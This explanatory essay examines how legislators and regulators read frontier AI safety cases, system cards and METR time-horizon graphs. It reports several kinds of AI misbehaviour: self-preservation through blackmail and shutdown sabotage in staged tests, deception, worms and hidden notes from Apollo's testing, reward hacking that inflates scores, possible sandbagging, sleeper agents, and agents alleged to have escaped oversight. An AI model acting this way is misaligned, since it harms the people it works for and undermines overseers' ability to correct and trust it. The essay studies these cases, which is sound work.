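# How Policymakers Read Safety Cases and Evaluation Reports for Frontier AI

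## The documents and their readers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and write up the results with their reasons for thinking a model is safe enough to train further or to release. Legislators, ministers and regulators, most of whom have no training in machine learning or computer security, must then act on these documents.

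Policymakers must often act before they have all the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote to help policymakers, calls this the "evidence dilemma": an early rule may lock in a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public open to serious harm. Developers' own documents provide some of the missing evidence.

### From test results to a safety case

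A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, often whether it can do something dangerous. A *safeguard* is a measure that limits harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. Developers describe both in a *system card*, the report they publish with a model. A *risk report* gives the developer's overall assessment of the danger from one or more models, and can be published at a different time from a model release.

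*Threshold labels* are a developer's names for levels of dangerous capability or risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two, "High" and "Critical". The company commits not to deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI itself set the thresholds that trigger these steps, and it can change them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redoing its safety rules.

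A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI companies took an interest. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues name three components: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two.

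A safety case differs from a list of test results because it includes an argument linking the results to a conclusion about safety. A system card may report that a model solved none of fifty hacking problems. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why failure on those problems means that real attackers would get little help. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument succeeds. Their illustrative case defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and results on fifty problems could not by themselves show that a system's risk is lower than that.

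Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case must justify the developer's own safety framework, the company-wide policy that sets its thresholds, as well as show that the developer followed it. The case must therefore explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy. An official who reads "the model did not reach High" learns how the company classified the model, but still needs to know why that classification implies safety.

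### A small argument about cyber misuse

In the simplest kind of safety case, the developer argues that the model is safe because tests show that it cannot do the harmful thing. This is called an *inability argument*. The example below uses an imaginary model, Model M, and invented numbers.

| Part | What the developer asserts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | For the next twelve months, people without hacking skills cannot use M, through the company's app, to shut down a hospital's computer network. | Sub-claims 1 to 3 together |
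| Sub-claim 1 | Such people have only two routes: exploiting a flaw in the hospital's software, or entering with a stolen password and working through the network. | A review of past attacks; interviews with security experts |
| Sub-claim 2 | M cannot give them a working attack on a software flaw. | M solved none of 50 test problems |
| Sub-claim 3 | M cannot guide them from a stolen password to the systems that run the wards. | In 20 trials on a simulated network, no untrained volunteer using M got that far |

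If only two routes exist and M enables neither, the top claim follows. This argument depends on the assumptions that the testers drew out the best M can do and that M did not underperform on purpose. It also requires that the test problems and the simulated network resemble real hospitals, and that users cannot add tools or training that make M much stronger within the year.

A specialist checking sub-claim 2 would ask how many attempts M had at each problem, with which tools and how much computing time. She would also ask whether the developer had switched off M's safeguards, because a refusal can look like inability in the score. She would know that zero out of fifty is a weaker result than it appears. If M's true success rate on such problems were 6 per cent, it would still fail all fifty about one time in twenty (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045), and an attacker can keep trying after M fails.

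A non-specialist reader can assess part of the argument without any of this. The reader has to know that "did not" is weaker than "cannot", and that the top claim covers unskilled people using the app, not a skilled criminal group or a thief who copies the model. The reader can also question sub-claim 1 by asking whether an attacker could buy ready-made malicious software and need M only for the instructions. That would be a *defeater*, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For the rest, the reader needs to know which questions to give to someone else, and whether that person depends on the developer.

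Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list questions that specialists have yet to settle, including how far anyone can rely on capability evaluations, whether testers draw out a model's full abilities, and whether future models might deliberately do badly. They conclude that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The inability argument about cyber misuse is also becoming unavailable for the strongest models, since a developer cannot argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities after placing it at a Critical cyber threshold. The developer must instead argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm.

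### Who reads, and what they must decide

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a company board or a regulator, acts on it. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues think safety cases are currently most useful for decisions within companies. Officials may therefore be reading a safety case written for someone with a different decision to make.

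Legislators and their staff decide what the law should require of all developers and whether the documents produced under it are good enough to rely on. They seldom have to decide whether a particular model is safe. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) presented OpenAI's request to the US Congress for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities. A member who takes up that request has to decide which capabilities should count and who should measure them.

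Ministers and senior officials have less time and narrower questions to answer: whether to seek access to a model, press a company to delay it, or reassure the public. They tend to state their conclusions in a single sentence. For example, after administration officials met six AI companies on 3 December 2026, the White House repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

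Regulators and law enforcers ask whether a developer has obeyed the law and whether its public statements were true, so they read a safety assurance as a statement that may be legally deceptive. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental testing was under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

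Technical staff in government institutes judge whether the evidence supports the claim. They are the best equipped of these readers, but they often have no power to act on what they find. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has different problems. *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story published in Spanish by N+, reported that the centre had no permanent leader, received 10 million dollars a year (about an eighth of the British institute's budget) and had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped. Without them, legislators have one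 fewer government assessment to compare with the developer's own.

### How the documents reach them

Much of the material reaches officials because companies choose to publish it. An earlier edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve company safety policies. When publication is voluntary, companies also choose what to leave out.

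California turned part of this practice into law with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that under this approach companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the means to check the claims. According to the report, the act is meant to produce evidence for later policy, which makes future legislators one of its intended audiences.

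New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both the Californian and the European rules. It uses "systemic" for the risks that either law names, so readers in Sacramento and Brussels will read the word with different statutes in mind.

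US federal officials may get access to a model before its release under a voluntary testing programme. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August 2026 and had still not released it in September. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency has a key role, but that its deputy director did not say which companies take part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which documents, if any, accompany the models.

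Six companies also signed a White House accord in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the accord's four voluntary commitments: internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside assessment, and a committee of the company's own board to receive the reports. CNA gives 31 January 2027 as the target date for those committees to review compliance.

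### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

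The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, how it confines the model during training, and how it monitors what the model does. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes who would read it. A colleague from outside the training team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the document and auditors get enough access to check it, but government officials are not among the readers described.

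The guidelines are also narrow in scope, applying to reinforcement learning but not to deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thought full adoption would put the field far ahead of current practice, but he doubted that all the items together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

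By 18 November, OpenAI had stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a wider duty for companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. They favour basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, so a legislator who received one would have to trust the company.

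### What is known about how officials read

Evidence on how policymakers read these documents comes from several sources, each with a different weakness. The public record of hearings, letters and lawsuits shows what officials said and did after receiving safety documents. It covers the right readers and texts, but a senator who quotes a score correctly may still have misunderstood it. Experiments on officials in other fields measure understanding or judgement directly, but use material unrelated to AI. Experiments on engineers and students use material closer in form to a safety case, but their readers do not answer to voters or ministers.

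The rest are proposals that nobody has yet shown to work with these readers. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, argue that such cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, which is a prediction about what those people will understand. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues arrange their report in layers, so that a general reader can stop after the first part and a specialist can go on to the detail. The design is sensible, but it would take an experiment to find out whether a busy official comes away with the right idea.

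The most direct study would give legislators or officials a real AI safety case and measure what they took from it. No published study of this kind had been found by December 2026, though one may exist. Even in older industries, Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

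## How a test result changes on its way to a hearing

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, testified before a US House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Most of the hearing was about China, but members also took up two of Anthropic's safety findings, one during the hearing and one in writing afterwards. Anthropic's figures, its testimony and the members' questions are all public, so readers can trace each finding from the test to the lawmaker and see where it changed. Two findings from one company are too few to establish how often results change in this way.

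### The blackmail test

Anthropic published the first finding in May 2025, in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, the testers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

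The testers also designed the scenario so that Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. They did this because the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The famous 84% blackmail rate comes from one version of this scenario, in which the emails stated that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable. The model chose blackmail more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic gave no percentage for that version. It also did not give the number of runs alongside the 84%.

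Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit". The two statements are compatible because 84% is the rate of blackmail in a scenario the testers had already found to produce it, while "rare" describes the model's behaviour across the company's wider testing. Readers who see only one of these statements will form very different ideas of the model depending on which one it is.

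Anthropic found concerning behaviour in many areas but did not believe that it amounted to a major new risk. It reasoned that the model had no coherent harmful tendencies, generally preferred to act safely, and was poor at pursuing harmful aims on its own. It added that people would probably give a more capable model more powerful tools, which might increase the risk somewhat.

### What reporters kept

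Press reports appeared within a day or so and left out different details. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, kept the fictional company, the prompt about long-term consequences and the two remaining options, and called the test "highly contrived". Shibu (2025), in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, kept the 84% figure and the two options but dropped the prompt and the detail that the new system shared the model's values. That headline also makes an ordinary user the target, but the target in the test was an invented engineer. Semafor's short headline, *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), still included the most important condition, that the blackmail occurred in simulations.

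Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* reported that the model attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions", after starting with less drastic efforts. The article didn't mention the prompt or that the test had closed off the model's alternatives. Readers could easily conclude that the model had other options and abandoned them.

Axios also cut a qualification from a quotation. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested an early version of Opus 4, had listed instances of the model trying to write self-propagating worms, forging legal documents and leaving hidden notes for later copies of itself. Axios quoted the list but left out the end of the sentence, where Apollo wrote that the attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

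Dropping a condition can make a result look better or worse. Shibu's 84% comes from the milder version of the test, so a reader who takes it as the rate for the whole experiment will slightly underestimate how often the model chose blackmail in the harsher version. But the reader will greatly overestimate how often the model would choose blackmail in ordinary use, which the test did not measure.

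### What reached the committee

A lawmaker who asks the developer may recover only some of the missing conditions. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) described a fictional company and "an extreme experimental situation", and added that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in the real world. But he too left out the instruction to think about goals and the absence of any third option. He gave the frequency only as "in some scenarios" and omitted the company's judgement that its findings did not amount to a major new risk.

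Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, then asked about the test. In the official transcript, in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he cites one of Clark's newsletters. He stressed that this was an experiment, which many headlines had not done, but he was less accurate about the other details. He named the model as "ChatGPT 4, Claude", called the engineer a chief engineer, and said the model avoided shutdown "despite clear instructions to the contrary".

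Anthropic's description of the blackmail test contains no such instruction, but a different test from the same weeks did include one. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, quoted the firm Palisade Research as finding that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dunn, or the newsletter he was quoting, may have merged the two tests. That would also explain the confusion between an OpenAI product and an Anthropic one, though nothing in the transcript confirms or rules this out.

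| Account | Staged test? | Prompt about goals? | Only two options? | How often | Anthropic's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card | Yes | Yes | Yes | 84% when the new system shares the model's values | No major new risk, some possible increase |
| Axios | Yes | No | No | "On multiple occasions" | Executives insist the model is safe |
| Nolan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most of the scenarios | Model generally prefers ethical means |
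| Shibu | Yes | No | Yes | 84%, no condition | "Rare and difficult to elicit" |
| Clark, testimony | Yes | No | No | "In some scenarios" | Not yet seen in the real world |
| Dunn, question | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Dunn then said the idea of his computer turning on him and using his banking data was concerning, and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Safety cases are meant to answer that question, and it is a fair one even though the test involved no bank account, because people do give AI agents access to private records.

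Clark replied that Dunn should not worry, because AI companies do this research, publish it openly and increasingly work with the government on it. But publishing research on a danger does not remove the danger, and Clark could have given a better answer from the system card. It reported that the model chose blackmail only after the testers had removed the options it otherwise chose, that it almost always acted openly, and that Anthropic had found no sign of the behaviour in ordinary settings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with Clark's conclusion but made the same complaint about the reasoning.

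Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said that it could, that such "sleeper agents" are very hard to find, and that checking one model would take an Anthropic team about a month. This made the earlier answer, that testing should reassure Dunn, look even weaker. Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better".

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had already asked about a follow-up study that Anthropic released the week before the hearing. Fortune (2025) reported that in the study's most extreme scenario, researchers gave several companies' models the chance to kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert, a set-up Anthropic called "extremely contrived". Krishnamoorthi described a single AI, named Alex, that chose to save itself and "essentially, kill the human". Clark began to explain that these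 were edge cases. Krishnamoorthi reduced this to "So the answer is yes", and Clark said, "Correct."

Clark's testimony also left out a comparison between models. Fortune reported that in the blackmail part of the follow-up, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 79% of the time. Clark told the committee that models from every major laboratory behave similarly, and that America can manage the problem at home but not in China. Members of a committee on China might have wanted to know that the Chinese model did no worse than the one from Clark's own company, although the gap in an artificial test does not mean DeepSeek-R1 is the safer product.

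### Refusals of biological-weapons questions

The second finding reached its reader with its numbers included. After the hearing, Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, sent Clark written questions. She wrote that, according to his testimony, DeepSeek's R1 would answer questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, and that US models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests".

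*Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic's reply of 10 September 2025, does not support the second half of that claim. The company had given three models 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528, the updated version of R1, refused 4 (17%), while two Claude 4 models refused 13 (54%) and 12 (50%). The Claude models therefore refused about three times as often as R1-0528, but failed to refuse roughly half of the questions.

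Clark's written testimony in June covered both versions of R1 that DeepSeek released in 2025, in January and May, and already gave the same three results, with percentages. It included no refusal figures for the January version, only the statement that both R1 models rarely refused. Stevens's question would be accurate if Clark had originally testified about a different test in which Claude refused everything, but he had not.

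The error more likely came from the sentence just before the numbers, where Clark wrote that "unlike Claude, the R1 models were uninhibited" when asked to apply their abilities to dangerous requests. Stevens's summary is a reasonable paraphrase of that sentence, but it describes the figures after it poorly. The transcript doesn't list her among the members present, so she or her staff probably worked from the written testimony. Anyone who did attend had seen a poster that gave the same impression from a single request, in which Claude declined to write a blog post promoting eating disorders and DeepSeek agreed to.

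The results also come from different tests. In the system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 gave harmless responses to more than 98% of simple requests that clearly broke its rules, across many subjects. When the company re-ran the biology requests with additional safeguards, these blocked every harmful response. "Consistently refuse" describes those results well. The 24 questions were harder and more specialised, and Clark did not say whether the Claude models answered them with the additional safeguards on. If the safeguards were off, the 50% may understate how often the product on sale would refuse. One Claude model was exactly at what Clark called the "expected 50% refusal threshold", but he did not explain who set that threshold or why.

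Refusal counts alone don't show how dangerous a model is, because a model that answers freely may have little useful to offer. In the same testimony, Clark reported that R1-0528 scored about 22 out of 100 on a set of tests on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80. R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions of one weaponisation test, but on most of this evidence the model that refused least was also the less capable one.

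Stevens had asked how urgent the threat was. Anthropic answered in September that it had found the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", although they frequently complied with harmful requests. In June, readers would have had to infer this from the scores. Anthropic also repeated the three refusal counts in September, this time without percentages, but did not point out that they contradicted her premise. Her mistake made Anthropic's own product look better, so the company had little reason to correct it.

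### Whether vivid cases help

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic wrote that it ran the follow-up study to give early warning of possible harm and to help develop protections before it happened. A member of its alignment-science team gave the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus a more political reason, saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk feel real (quoted in Willison 2026). One unnamed employee does not speak for the company, but the remark suggests that at least some of the people involved wanted the result to be retold as a story.

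Critics think that such stories mislead. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the researchers had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get the behaviour they wanted. Nobody seriously disputes the fact. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, wrote of "iterating hundreds of prompts", in a post reproduced in the forum discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*

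Lynch's answer was that the prompts had been tuned on Claude and then produced blackmail in every other frontier model too. Willison reports that Anthropic tested 16 models in total for *Agentic Misalignment*. A mere quirk of Claude's should not have carried over so widely. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a defence of the method, also stresses how similar the rates were across companies. This is a good reply to the charge that the result was a fluke, but it does not answer the worry about frequency, since all the models faced the same artificial choice and may all have learned from similar fiction how such a plot is supposed to go.

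The worms and forged documents that Apollo reported are weaker evidence than the blackmail rate. Apollo presented them as evidence of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. But readers can't tell from a list of instances how many runs produced nothing of the kind, and Apollo had used prompts that invited such reasoning. Anthropic's researchers thought the findings were largely, though not entirely, explained by the early version's severe tendency to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt. But Apollo also compared models and found that this version deceived more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests.

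Goldman worried that other companies might publish less if every candid system card produced headlines about an evil machine. She still wanted the results published, with enough context for people to understand them.

A staged test can show that a model is capable of blackmail under some conditions, which is worth a legislator's time. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has since shown that AI systems can do serious harm outside a test, but not how often a model would blackmail its user. The 84% figure is close to useless for estimating that, so Dunn lost little by leaving it out. It mattered more that he didn't hear why Anthropic thought the risk was limited, so he could not examine or reject its reasons.

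The vivid cases did get attention. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the hearing the most serious discussion of human-level AI that Congress had ever held. Clark used the blackmail test to support his request for more federal capacity to test models. Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the morning's testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Much of that testimony was about China, and his next question was whether building data centres abroad was risky. Later he asked whether getting safety right might cause America to lose the race.

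## How scores, success rates and trend graphs are read

Readers can conclude too much from a test result even when it is reported with all its conditions. They may infer reasoning ability from a score on science questions, or treat three successes in ten runs as a precise 30% success rate. Policymakers encounter both problems in system cards and in a widely shared METR graph that expresses AI progress in hours of human work.

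### Matching a claim to its test

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reduces the problem to three questions: what exactly someone is claiming about the system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

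The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right. Salaudeen and colleagues compare three claims that a developer might base on a high score:

1. The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. GPQA mostly supports this, since experts wrote questions of the right kind.
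2. The model can answer specialised questions across the sciences. This needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering, and picking an option is different from composing an answer.
3. The model can reason at graduate level in general. GPQA largely fails to support this. A developer would have to show that the model also does well on other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles, and that GPQA scores agree with established tests of reasoning.

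*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a score from a test too narrow to support one claim may still be good evidence for a smaller one. A model that solves olympiad problems can probably solve textbook algebra too, but it may lack the common sense and adaptability of human reasoning.

The wording of a report can make it easier to mistake a test score for a broader claim about ability. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the International AI Safety Report, told policymakers that leading models had gone from about 75% to 85% on GPQA, a set of "PhD-level multiple-choice questions". That wording describes only performance on the test, but a reader who remembers "PhD-level" and forgets "multiple-choice" will come close to concluding that the models have PhD-level ability.

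The three questions also work on safety claims. Applying them to Clark's refusal figures exposes Representative Stevens's misreading, and an official can spot that kind of mismatch without training. Other mismatches require a specialist who would know, for example, whether GPQA scores predict anything else. Salaudeen and colleagues do not report testing their guide with policymakers, so its effect on policymakers' judgement is unknown.

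### How METR calculates a time horizon

Developers keep replacing tests that have become too easy, so scores from different years are hard to join into one trend. METR's answer was to measure the difficulty of every task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a later version with more tasks. The calculation has five steps:

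1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) counted about 230, which take a person anything from one second to more than 20 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR records two hours. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
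3. The AI model gets tools and attempts each task six times, and a program scores the result.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the scores. The curve starts near 100% success for very short tasks and falls towards zero as tasks get longer.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's *50% time horizon*. The length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

The curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

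METR measured a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the same tasks. Those two points give a k of about 0.8. The curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a model may fail some tasks much shorter than its horizon and complete some that are much longer.

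### Sixteen hours at 50%

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as about 4 hours. Based on METR's curve, the model should therefore fail one in five tasks that take a person four hours. Someone who gave it ten 16-hour tasks should expect about five failures and would have to check all ten to find them.

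The 16 hours are the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the project could be much quicker, so a 16-hour task may take that employee far less than two days.

A 50% success rate could mean that a model solves half the tasks every time or that it solves every task half the time. METR reports that GPT-5's results fell between these two cases. On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

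The difference matters when the task is dangerous. A company that wants to delegate its accounts will find a 50% failure rate unacceptable, but an attacker who can see whether an attack worked can try again. If each attempt at a task were a coin toss, fewer than 2 in 100 tasks would remain unsolved after six attempts (0.5^6 ≈ 0.016). GPT-5's results suggest that many more would remain unsolved, because trying again does little on tasks the model always fails. An official assessing a cyber risk should therefore ask for the share of tasks the model solved at least once, as well as the average.

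The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain. METR found that its logistic curve tends to slope too gently, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR does not publish figures such as a 99% horizon because it has too few tasks to support them. Taken literally, GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute.

A model's success rate depends on how testers count cheating. A model sometimes gets a task marked as solved by exploiting the scoring program, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR finding that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. Suppose a model has 50 legitimate successes, 10 cheats and 40 failures in 100 runs. Its success rate is 60% if the cheats count as successes, 50% if they count as failures and 56% if the tester excludes them.

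On a curve as gentle as GPT-5's, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% would make the time horizon about 1.6 times as long. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating. None of the three is simply correct, because a cheating run does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

### What people read into the graph

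In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx of METR told the article's author, Grace Huckins, that people were "reading too much into the graph". *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) repeated the remark. METR (2026) recommended Huckins's article as "particularly nuanced".

A common mistake is to leave out the success rate. Even Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page for people who follow these numbers closely, refers to the longest task a model "can complete", though it goes on to describe the method correctly. The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, omits both the success rate and the kind of work. Readers may also mistake the horizon for how long a model runs. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust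 it* introduces METR as a group that tests "how long" AI systems can handle difficult tasks on their own, and a hurried reader could easily miss the mention of human time that immediately follows.

Others apply the result to all work. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many people took the original study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists, people afraid of catastrophe and chief executives all finding support in the same trend line. METR measured neither job losses nor the chance of an AI takeover. It applied the method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in a list of limitations for METR that the horizons for mathematics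 were similar to the original ones, but those for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Readers of trend graphs can also mistake growth in task length for equal growth in ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. It was the length of the tasks that had doubled, and a task twice as long need not be twice as hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the time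 by the same amount, so the two increases look the same size.

Finally, readers treat each point on a trend graph as exact. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which created an impression of sudden acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argued that the interval, from 5 to 66 hours, was too wide for anyone to tell whether the acceleration was real.

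These examples come from journalists and commentators, so they show which interpretations are circulating, but not what a minister or a committee's staff believe after seeing the graph. Officials are among the intended readers, however. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox recommends the graph as the one indicator that a "busy and overworked policymaker" should follow. His key message specifies software tasks but omits the 50% success rate, and he leaves the nuances until later in the piece, where a busy reader may not see them.

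Bengio and colleagues told policymakers that the length of software and research tasks the best systems could complete "with 50% reliability" had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. This summary is short but still gives the kind of task and the success rate, omitting only how uncertain the two lengths are.

### Whether the measure itself is sound

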